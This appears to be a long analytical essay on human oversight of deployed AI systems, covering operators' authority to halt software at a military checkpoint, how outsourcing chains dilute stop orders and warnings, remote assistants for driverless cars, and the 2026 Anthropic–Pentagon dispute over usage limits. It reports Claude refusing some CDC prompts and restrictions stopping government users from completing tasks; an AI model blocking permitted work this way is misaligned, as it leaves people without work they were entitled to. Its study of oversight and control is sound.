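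The objection to immunity is that it invites needless halts. An operator with complete immunity has no selfish reason to leave a system on after noticing anything odd. Suppose a needless halt does society 1 unit of harm and a missed fault does 49, and operators have 1,000 doubts in a year, of which 1 per cent concern real faults. Halting every time does 990 units of harm and never halting does 490, so complete immunity is worse than none. If 10 per cent of the doubts concern real faults, the figures are 900 and 4,900, and immunity is worth having. Much therefore depends on how well operators can tell real faults from harmless oddities, which is a reason to train them before giving them immunity.

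Operators who halt a system could also bear a small burden. In the example, a burden of about 0.2 brings the operator's threshold down to society's 2 per cent. The aviation rules already impose one of about that size, since a captain who breaks the flight rules in an emergency may have to explain it in writing. An AI operator who had to write a page after every halt would hesitate to stop the system for convenience, but would probably still stop it to keep armed guards from confronting a school bus full of children. The immunity should not cover someone who halts a system out of spite or makes up the reason.

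Immunity for operators who halt the software carries a particular danger at a military gate. An attacker who knows that operators halt it readily could send a few strange-looking vans to provoke a halt, then send the bomb an hour later. The base would need enough guards to search every vehicle by hand while the software is off. A needless halt would then mainly delay drivers, and the base could excuse the operator.

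## How outsourcing divides responsibility for oversight

The base may be willing to excuse an operator who halts the software needlessly, but it doesn't employ the operators on half the shifts. One works for the company and another for its subcontractor, and both firms have their own reasons to keep the software running. The government has to act through the contracts to change how those two people work or to find out what they have seen.

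### Down the chain and back up

Suppose the base commander hears about the school bus and decides that operators should take the software offline after ten false flags in a day. The soldier and the civil servant can receive that instruction within the hour. For the other two shifts, the commander asks the contracting officer, who checks whether the contract already allows it and, if not, orders a change. The company, called the main or "prime" contractor, prices the change and turns the order into a procedure. The subcontractor receives the procedure as an amendment to its own agreement and adds a line to the freelancer's checklist.

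A commander's instruction about when to halt a system can change as it passes through the company to the subcontractor. For example, a company worried about needless downtime writes "ten confirmed false flags". The subcontractor chooses the company's site manager to confirm them, but the manager is asleep at night. Nobody has disobeyed the commander, yet the night shift can never reach the ten confirmed flags needed to halt the system.

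The government has a contract only with the main company, so the contracting officer can't fix a problem by going directly to the subcontractor. The government can require the main company to include particular clauses in the subcontract, but normally only that company can enforce the subcontract.

An operator's warning has to pass up the chain of contracts and can become vaguer at each step. For example, a freelancer might tell the subcontractor's manager that the software labels every bus as a bomb. The manager, who wants to keep the work, tells the company about "an elevated false-positive rate". The company writes "classifier tuning ongoing" in its monthly report, below an excellent figure for availability. The contracting officer's representative, who monitors the contract, may then read the availability figure and miss the problem.

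| Link in the chain | An instruction on its way down | A warning on its way up |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and contracting officer | waits while the officer checks the contract's scope and funds | may stop here if it looks like a technical detail |
| Contracting officer and main contractor | becomes a change with a price | arrives as a line in a periodic report |
| Main contractor and subcontractor | picks up wording that limits the company's costs | loses the words that might alarm the customer |
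| Subcontractor and operator | shrinks to a checklist item | may never reach paper |

Even honest intermediaries lose messages. If each of the four people between the freelancer and the commander passes a warning on intact nine times in ten, it reaches the commander intact about 66 per cent of the time.

The freelancer can mention the buses to the watch officer, who is close by and commands the guards, and the officer can tell them to ignore the flags. This may be the quickest remedy, but it relies on the same officer who asked that the system stay on, and contractor reprisal law probably doesn't protect the remark.

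### What the government may hand over

Federal purchasing rules prohibit contracts for "inherently governmental functions", which a 1998 statute defines as functions so closely related to the public interest that government employees must perform them. The rules' examples include commanding military forces, deciding agency policy and awarding contracts, but not watching a screen.

In 2011, the White House's procurement office issued guidance with a test for less obvious cases. A function is inherently governmental if the person doing it commits the government to one course of action among several, and no existing policies or procedures limit the choice. A contractor may develop options or carry out a decision as long as an official can override the result. But the office warned that a contractor's work can be so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that it pre-empts the official's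 judgement.

Outsourcing AI oversight can easily separate formal responsibility for a decision from the actual review of the case. For example, a contractor's staff might check a benefits model's recommendations while an official signs 300 of them a day. The official would still make the decisions on paper, but the last person to examine each case properly would be someone working for the contractor.

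A separate rule limits how closely officials may supervise a contractor's staff. Under a personal services contract, the staff become, in effect, government employees. An agency needs statutory authority to sign such a contract, because the government is supposed to hire its employees through the civil service system. The main sign of a personal services contract is that a government officer or employee supervises and controls the staff more or less continuously. Other signs include work on government premises with government equipment, a need that lasts more than a year, and civil servants who do the same job elsewhere.

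The checkpoint desk shows most of those signs, so a careful contracting officer will tell the watch officer to keep some distance from the company's operator. The rule allows conversation, but a watch officer who has learned not to direct contractor staff may also stop asking them what they have noticed.

The government can still suspend the work. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.242-15 Stop-Work Order* (2026), the contracting officer may order the company in writing to stop all or part of the work for 90 days, or longer if both sides agree. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.3* contains the same clause in a working contract. The company must comply immediately and keep its costs down. According to GovContractFinder's *How should contractors respond to a government stop-work order in 2026?*, the officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work, and the company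 may claim extra time and money if the order is cancelled. The regulation has traditionally required someone senior to the contracting officer to approve the order. Its examples of reasons to stop work are technical advances and changes of programme, and do not include danger.

The clause gives the operator no power. It also stops the contractor's work without necessarily stopping the software. If the contracting officer suspends the checkpoint contract, the company's operator leaves. Unless somebody takes the software offline first, flags keep arriving on the guards' tablets with nobody to cancel them. An order that suspends oversight of a running system should therefore specify what state to leave the system in.

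Workers at Brookhaven can stop hazardous work themselves only because of the US Department of Energy's separate safety rule. The stop-work clause applies only to the main contractor, which needs its own right to stop its subcontractors. BuyandSell's *Stop Work Order*, an archived Canadian government text, avoids that problem by expressly covering subcontractors' work.

The government is rewriting the whole regulation, so anyone looking up these rules needs to check the numbering. In the March 2026 edition, the stop-work clause was still 52.242-15, and section 42.1305(b) still covered when officers should use it. Schwabe's *Part 7* (2025), a law firm's working copy of the older text, covers inherently governmental functions in Subpart 7.5. The limits on personal services have traditionally been in section 37.104.

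Agencies have also had interim rewritten text since September 2025, when the FAR Council, which is in charge of the regulation, released *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025) and then *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025), which covers Part 42. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reports that the council published its first proposals for permanent rules on 23 June 2026 and may renumber every clause to begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. A second batch, described in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, includes the parts on incentives, options and subcontracting. Because the permanent rules are still pending, Pillsbury's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* advises treating the interim text as provisional. A contract generally keeps the clauses it had when the parties signed it, so the safest clause number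 to use is the one in the contract.

### Dickinson on drones and contractors

These rules assume that someone can identify the decision and the official who makes it. Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, doubts that this is possible once a military both automates and outsources. Contracting spreads a decision across people outside the chain of command, and automation spreads it further, to engineers and whoever wrote the targeting criteria. She argues that together they cause more trouble than the sum of their separate effects.

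Dickinson's main evidence is the American drone programme of the 2010s. A 24-hour patrol by Predator or Reaper drones could need up to 350 people, many of them contractors who maintained the aircraft, helped with take-off and landing, and watched the live video. The Air Force said contractors made no targeting decisions, but she cites a 2013 press report that a contractor reviewing footage had essentially directed a Navy SEAL to a target.

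She then asks whom a court could punish if such a system killed civilians unlawfully. The doctrine of command responsibility makes a superior liable for a subordinate's war crime if the superior had effective control over the subordinate and knew or should have known about the crime. An official who supervises a large contract in general terms probably doesn't have that control over the contractor's staff. The doctrine also requires the subordinate to have a guilty mind, which a machine lacks.

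Dickinson gives the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for enemy radar and dives into it. If a Harpy killed a large number of civilians, a prosecutor could consider charging the person able to override it, the area commander, the engineers or the people who supplied the intelligence. Each may have done a small job competently. Dickinson contrasts these people with the Nazi officials whom the philosopher David Luban describes as wilfully blind, because a contractor who maintains one component may truly not know what the whole system is doing.

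The American and British governments hold that the last human to make a decision about the weapon should be responsible. Dickinson finds this inadequate because no single person really makes the decision. The rule is also hard on operators, since the last human is often someone at a screen. If that person works for a contractor, they may have had no authority to stop anything.

The gap Dickinson identifies is limited to accidents, since courts can convict contractors who commit crimes themselves, as they did with the Blackwater guards. Criminal punishment may be the wrong tool for accidents anyway. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar whom Dickinson discusses, prefers civil liability for them. A government that had to pay damages would at least have a reason to write better contracts. Dividing responsibility can also cause problems before anyone dies, because everyone involved can reasonably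 assume that stopping the system is somebody else's job.

### Civilian operators in armed conflict

A contractor's employee who helps to select targets may also lose legal protection from attack. Contractors and civil servants are civilians, and Additional Protocol I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The United States accepts a version of this rule. Civilians who take a direct part also lack a soldier's immunity for lawful acts of war, so a state that captures them may be able to prosecute them for a killing that would have been lawful for a soldier. Civilians authorised to accompany the armed forces are generally entitled to prisoner-of-war status, but that doesn't clearly prevent such a prosecution.

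The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a test in 2009. An act counts as direct participation if it meets all of these conditions:

- it is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack
- the harm would follow directly from the act, or from a coordinated operation of which the act is an integral part
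- the person does it to support one side against the other

Identifying a target for a particular attack meets the test for direct participation, while building the software in a factory normally doesn't. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* doesn't adopt the whole test, but it also treats relaying information for immediate use in combat as direct participation.

At the checkpoint, whether the operator is taking part in hostilities depends on the guards' orders. If the guards are looking for thieves and smugglers, the operator is not taking part. If an enemy force is sending car bombs and the guards shoot at flagged vehicles, flagging one looks very much like identifying a target. An officer could therefore change the operator's legal position by changing the guards' orders, without amending the contract or telling the company, so a sensible company would ask to be notified of such changes.

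Lawyers also disagree about how long the loss of protection lasts. The Red Cross committee holds that civilians regain protection once they have finished the act and returned from it. The Pentagon's manual gives less protection to people who take part repeatedly. For an operator who sends flags on every shift and sleeps in a hotel in town, the view the enemy holds could affect whether it treats the operator as a lawful target at the hotel. The disagreement matters less on the base, which the enemy may attack anyway if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive.

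A government that wants to keep its contractors out of hostilities may let only soldiers approve attacks. That is no reason to deny contractors the authority to halt the system. A contractor who removes a vehicle from the target list or switches off the software does the enemy no harm, and so doesn't risk losing a civilian's protection.

### Uptime, speed and renewal

A contract's payment terms affect whether an operator will do what the contract allows. Many service contracts set an availability target, the share of the time for which a system must be working. A target of 99.5 per cent allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. An operator who took the checkpoint software offline for one eight-hour shift would miss the target.

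Governments and contractors rarely publish the payment terms for overseeing military software, but commercial contracts show how availability targets work. Amazon's standard terms for its cloud servers have given customers credit for 10 per cent of the bill if monthly availability falls below 99.99 per cent, 30 per cent below 99 per cent, and the whole bill below 95 per cent. The supplier therefore loses a tenth of its fee after about four minutes of downtime in a month, and nothing more until about seven hours. If a contract for oversight used the same steps, halting a suspicious model would cost the contractor least when a crash had just triggered one of these penalties.

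Availability also doesn't measure accuracy. A classifier that wrongly flags every bread van is fully available, and taking it offline counts as a failure. The earlier calculation, in which an operator halted at a 50 per cent chance of a fault, set the operator's loss from a needless halt at 10. If the company loses money over the halt and punishes the operator, raising the operator's loss to 20, the operator waits until a fault is 67 per cent likely.

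Speed quotas make faults harder to notice. Someone who has to clear each alert in twenty seconds can't check a second camera, and they clear no alerts while the system is off. Some pressure for speed is reasonable, because drivers are waiting in the sun and a slow operator can also be dangerous. This pressure does the most harm when the company records speed and nobody checks whether the answers were right.

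Renewal decisions put subtler pressure on the company. US service contracts often run for one year with several option years. The government can extend the contract by written notice, and it doesn't have to explain a decision not to. Officials also rate the company's performance, and other agencies read those ratings before awarding their own contracts. If the option is due in March, the operators understand that switching the software off in February could hurt the company's chances of renewal, even if no one threatens it.

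An agency can also reward caution by deducting money for false flags as well as downtime. The company would then lose money by leaving a bad classifier on. But it would also have a reason to undercount the false flags, so somebody else, perhaps the guards, should count them.

### The remote staff behind driverless cars

Driverless cars are a civilian example of a long chain. When a car can't interpret a scene, it sends a request for help to a remote assistant in an office. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that its remote assistants are its own employees in Texas and Pennsylvania, and that a non-retaliation policy covers those who report safety concerns (Aurora, 2026).

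By contrast, Waymo's letter to the senator, sent the same day, says that about half of the remote assistants for its driverless taxis work in two cities in the Philippines, where outside vendors oversee them with Waymo's direct supervision. The letter doesn't name the vendors. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) found that none of the other six companies it surveyed used overseas staff.

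Waymo's assistants can't drive a car and don't watch it between requests. When the car sends a question, an assistant answers, but the car's software can reject the advice. The software has usually resolved the problem before anyone replies. A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions and can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour. As of February, Waymo had never used that function outside training. Tesla's remote staff, by comparison, can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour.

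Even so, an assistant's answer can matter a great deal. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The NTSB also reports that after another Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, an assistant called the emergency services and directed the car to the curb.

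Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the industry calls them, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe together. The Austin case supports him because the car had stopped correctly but went on after a person gave it the wrong answer.

The investigators had already placed the assistant in Novi, Michigan, when Markey's office suggested that the assistant might not have held a US driving licence. The case is therefore poor evidence against overseas staff. It is also a reason not to expect too much from rules about location, which wouldn't have changed the answer in Austin. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would require remote staff for driverless trucks to be in the United States. Such rules could shorten delays,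 since a message typically takes 250 milliseconds between a Waymo car and its overseas staff, compared with 150 within the United States.

An assistant in the Philippines may be better protected from dismissal than one in Michigan, where employment is at will. Philippine law allows an employer to dismiss someone only for a recognised cause, after notice and a chance to respond, but those causes include wilfully disobeying a lawful and reasonable order. If Waymo asks the vendor to take an assistant off the account, the vendor may not need to dismiss that person. In some circumstances, it can instead leave them unassigned and unpaid for up to six months.

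Neither Philippine nor US law deals well with an assistant in the Philippines who fears for the safety of children in Texas. The Philippine right to refuse dangerous work covers dangers in the workplace. A US statute protects employees of vehicle manufacturers and parts suppliers who report safety defects or refuse to take part in violations of vehicle safety law, but a Philippine staffing vendor is probably not a manufacturer or supplier, and the statute may not apply abroad. In practice, the assistant depends mostly on Philippine law and the vendor for protection.

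Assistants wouldn't stop Waymo's cars by refusing to work. Waymo encourages tired assistants to log out, and its system then passes their requests to someone else. That is a good way to manage fatigue, but the system would also reassign the requests of an assistant who logged out because the software kept misreading buses.

Waymo judges assistants on correctness and handling time, and those who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain. The wrong answer of "no" to the question in Austin sent a car past children, whereas a wrong "yes" would have delayed it. If Waymo treats both mistakes as equally serious, assistants have no personal reason to lean towards the safer answer.

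Companies and regulators make the bigger decisions. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had been reporting violations since the start of the school year. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update in December 2025, a month before the car passed the bus in January. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a California regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways and the company suspended freeway rides across the country. At Bot Auto, a driverless trucking company, remote assistants can help shut down a truck, but FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* describes them doing so at a police officer's direction, which falls short of stop authority because the officer makes the judgement.

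### Would a contractor oversee a system better?

There is a reasonable case for outsourcing oversight. Few people understand how a model fails, and companies can usually pay them more than the government can. Soldiers change posts every few years, while a contractor may watch the same road for five years. Dickinson notes that contractors often become the experts and can spot patterns on the ground more easily than their military counterparts.

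The expertise belongs to the supplier, so the agency has fewer people who can tell whether the supplier is right, and it may lose that expertise as soon as the contract ends. Contractors that replace government workers have had to offer those workers first refusal of the new jobs. The Federal Register (2026) notice on the rewrite of Part 7 would remove that requirement. An agency that outsources a desk could then more easily lose the civil servants who had learned how the software behaves.

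The other argument is that contractors are independent of the chain of command. The watch officer can't threaten the company's operator with a court-martial for disobedience or write the operator's annual appraisal. In principle, that operator is freer than a corporal to tell a colonel that the software is broken.

A contractor that employs a system's operator still has to please its military client, whose contracting officer can have the operator removed. The conflict is worse at a checkpoint where the company that runs the software also employs the person meant to catch its mistakes. Outsourcing makes an overseer independent only if the overseer's company earns nothing from keeping the system on and answers to an office that doesn't need it on. An agency could hire a separate firm for oversight and have the agency's own safety office manage that contract.

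Outside auditors already come fairly close to this. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, spent several days at one of its sites and confirmed that the programme followed the industry's best practice. The wrong answer in Austin came early the next year. An auditor can check how a company trains and supervises its assistants, but the person on shift still has to recognise the bus. The case for outsourcing is therefore strongest for testing and auditing. Outsourcing live oversight is justified only if the contract gives the operator powers that the standard clauses leave out.

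### Clauses that could restore the missing powers

Dickinson has proposed using contracts to bind private firms to public values. An agency could use its contract to provide most of what the checkpoint operators lack.

A contract clause on stop authority would name the person on each shift who may take the system offline without prior approval if they reasonably believe it is malfunctioning in a way that endangers people. The clause should also define "offline" and state who may restart the system and what check must come first. At a military gate, the commander should be able to order a restart, because the commander is responsible for the base's defence, but only in writing. This division also fits the rules on outsourcing, because an official keeps the final decision, and the operator's power to stop the system comes from the contract and does not depend on an official's supervision.

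A direct-reporting clause would require the operator to send every halt notice and serious warning to the contracting officer's representative and the company at the same time. The operator's own words would then reach the agency without passing through two managers who worry about contract renewal. Reports should also go to an office outside the programme, in case the representative is the one who wants to keep the system on. The company may reasonably fear that operators will send the customer complaints about problems they only half understand, so the clause could give it a day to add comments, but no right to edit the reports.

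A clause against penalties has to protect the company as well as the operator, or the company will discourage halts in some other way. Good-faith halts would not count as downtime. The stop-work clause already compensates a company when the contracting officer suspends work, and an agency could treat an operator's halt similarly. To avoid paying companies to be idle, it could cover their costs but not their profit, as federal construction contracts already do for some delays. The company would promise not to dismiss, discipline or reassign the operator over a halt, and the government would promise not to use its removal power over one. Every subcontract would have to repeat these terms.

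The clause's main weakness is enforcement, because the operator isn't a party to the government's contract and may be unable to sue on it unless the clause expressly gives them that right. An agency could strengthen the clause by putting it in a regulation. This would also help operators if Congress passes the bill protecting contractor employees who refuse to violate a regulation.

Contract renewal is harder to control. An agency can order its officials to leave good-faith halts out of a company's ratings, and can have someone who never asked for the system to stay on decide whether to exercise the option year. But it can't easily prove why an official chose another supplier.

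Under these clauses, the freelancer could switch the software off after the school bus incident, email the representative and collect the full day rate. But the subcontractor could still stop offering shifts a month later without giving a reason. To prevent that, the contract could guarantee a minimum number of paid shifts after any good-faith halt.

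## When the supplier itself refuses

Suppose the company that built the checkpoint software forbids customers from using its flags to decide whom to shoot. If one operator refuses an order, the next person at the desk may still carry it out, but the supplier's refusal affects every shift, including operators who saw nothing wrong with the order.

A company cannot be court-martialed, and a customer that dislikes a supplier's conditions normally buys from someone else. In 2026 the US government went much further and declared the AI company Anthropic a risk to national security after the company refused to drop two conditions.

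### Terms, technical limits and withdrawal

A company can refuse through usage terms in which the customer promises not to use the product for certain purposes. It can also build limits into the product, for instance by training a model to decline some requests, or withdraw the service.

In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, by disabling some services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft acted after a review.

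Technical limits can block work that the supplier never meant to block. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some prompts from the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

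### Two conditions Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

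Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company said AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon denied wanting either use. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The argument was therefore mostly about who would decide on these uses and who could later change that decision.

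Two episodes added to the Pentagon's distrust. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, says Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to the use.

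### The deadline of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could compromise government systems. Or he might treat the company as essential, rather than as a danger to national security, and invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

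Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered on social media that every federal agency stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. Hegseth then ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

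The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Michael that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which different courts review, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March, while the appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

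| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | an "adversary" | "any person" |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | yes, the law targets covert sabotage | no |
| Why the government acted | to punish public criticism | because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
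| Result | designation set aside | designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin found that section 3252 concerns hidden acts such as planting malicious code, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also ruled against the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor ban. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

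In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the broader 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training, which the majority thought could amount to manipulating a product to deny its function. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing a task.

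Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words like "sabotage". She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label. Her warning seems right. Under the majority's reading, almost any AI company that trains its model to refuse something could qualify for the label, and companies will know that when they write their terms.

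For now the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them, but other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

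The government kept working with the company in the meantime. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity capabilities, and Amodei discussed it with the White House. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but according to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could do neither. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a main contractor and cannot then alter it, shut it down or read what users type. A safeguard scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its two conditions were therefore promises it had no technical means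 of enforcing.

The government narrowed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk that a future version might contain something harmful. The appeals court accepted the second concern, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and will need new versions.

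If a supplier withholds its next version, the customer still has an ageing model that works, and months to find another. A sabotaged version would be much worse if testing missed it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, so the remaining difference was whether officials trusted the company.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order and published parts of it the next day. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That limit would weaken if the department relaxed its policy. In early March OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

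OpenAI gave up more contractual control than Anthropic but kept more practical control. By its account, its models run only in the cloud, where it operates and updates its own safety filters, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater". But they give OpenAI some means of noticing a breach, which Anthropic lacked. They also give it something closer to an off switch, although the Pentagon's stated main fear about Anthropic was that it would have one.

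The published excerpts do not give OpenAI's staff the authority to halt the system. They say the company could end the contract if the government broke it. But an engineer who saw a forbidden use would first have to convince managers, who might not have the clearance to hear the details.

### What "any lawful use" leaves to the operator

Operators' refusals cannot fully replace a supplier's limits, because the two cover different uses. Anthropic's conditions ruled out uses that it considered unsafe, even if they might be legal. Soldiers' duty to refuse covers only manifestly unlawful orders, and civil servants may disobey an order only if it would actually violate a law, rule or regulation. If a supplier drops its limits and the government judges what is lawful, operators therefore gain no right to refuse uses that are lawful but reckless.

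Suppose a Pentagon analyst is told to combine phone location data, bought from a broker, with the social media posts of everyone who attended a protest. US agencies have bought such data without warrants, and no statute clearly forbids it. Under Anthropic's terms, the analyst could at least have pointed out that the department had promised not to do this. If the terms allow "any lawful use" and a department lawyer approves the work, the analyst can object only on personal grounds and has little protection for acting on that objection.

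The two disputed uses are also those where an operator is least able to intervene. Each analyst in a surveillance programme may see only a few harmless-looking queries. Nobody approves individual attacks by a fully autonomous weapon, so only the people who build, authorise or activate it can refuse.

A supplier's limits on use can also depend on operators to report breaches. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone told it. The law protecting contractor employees who report wrongdoing does not list the software's supplier among the people they may tell, and passing on classified details could be a crime. When Anthropic's executive asked a contractor about one operation, the question was used as evidence against the company.

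### Lawyers, commanders, courts and Congress

Military lawyers can prevent far more than an operator can, because one legal opinion may stop a particular use of a system across a whole command. They may also catch some unreliable systems, since a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific target is unlawful under the law of war. But they can only advise, and their own jobs are not secure. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be "roadblocks".

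Commanders can set rules stricter than the law, and a contract that permits every lawful use does not require them to adopt any of those uses. A commander who has seen Claude fail can forbid its use for targeting. But the next commander can lift the ban, and a superior can order it lifted sooner.

Courts usually intervene late. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that people who feared government surveillance had no standing to sue because they could not show that they were certain to be monitored. Judges also hesitate to overrule the military on technology. The majority in Anthropic's case held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

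Congress could do the most for operators. A statute against a particular kind of AI surveillance would narrow every contract that permits "any lawful use" and give civil servants a legal ground for refusing. Congress did little with its power in this dispute. Section 3252 required Hegseth to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he had considered. He sent six identical letters with no such explanation, and Congress did not ask for more.

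These checks are stronger than an operator acting alone, but most of them work before or after the event. The operator may be the only person present when a use that a lawyer approved in general terms goes wrong in a specific case. Reporting and the authority to stop the system are therefore more valuable under "any lawful use" terms, but the operator's presence is a poor reason to rely on refusal.

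### Should a supplier set limits on lawful use?

The first argument for government control is that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not a chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. People who like Anthropic's two conditions might object to those set by a supplier whose owner opposes defending a particular ally. If Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for someone at a software company to answer the phone.

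Suppliers can reply that they know their products best. When an aircraft manufacturer states the load at which a wing may fail, people don't regard that as a veto over air policy. Amodei made this argument in January, writing that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and were not "second-guessing" the department's expertise. The argument is convincing for autonomous weapons but less so for surveillance, where Anthropic objected largely that the law had fallen behind, because a company has no special authority on what the law should be.

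It doesn't need any, though, if it is only declining to sell. A brief by former senior national security officials, quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, argues that the government may choose another product but may not punish a company for its beliefs about dangerous uses. That seems the better place to draw the line. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, so dropping Claude would have kept military decisions with the government without threatening Anthropic's other business. The threat to use the Defense Production Act is harder to defend, because it would have forced a company to supply a product for tasks it believed the product could not perform safely.

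### When a service stops in the middle of a mission

The strongest practical argument against supplier limits is that a system might stop working while in use. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Something similar may have happened in Ukraine in 2022. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had ordered a cut in Starlink coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops lost communications. SpaceX, Musk's company, which runs the Starlink satellite internet service, called the report inaccurate.

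In February 2026, however, it was the customer that suddenly cut off the tool, which leaves operators with the same problem as a cut-off by the supplier. Within hours of Trump's post, agencies began blocking Claude. The State Department told staff to "strip them out", and part of the Energy Department told teams to pause work that used it. On 2 March, the health department was still asking employees to work out what depended on Claude.

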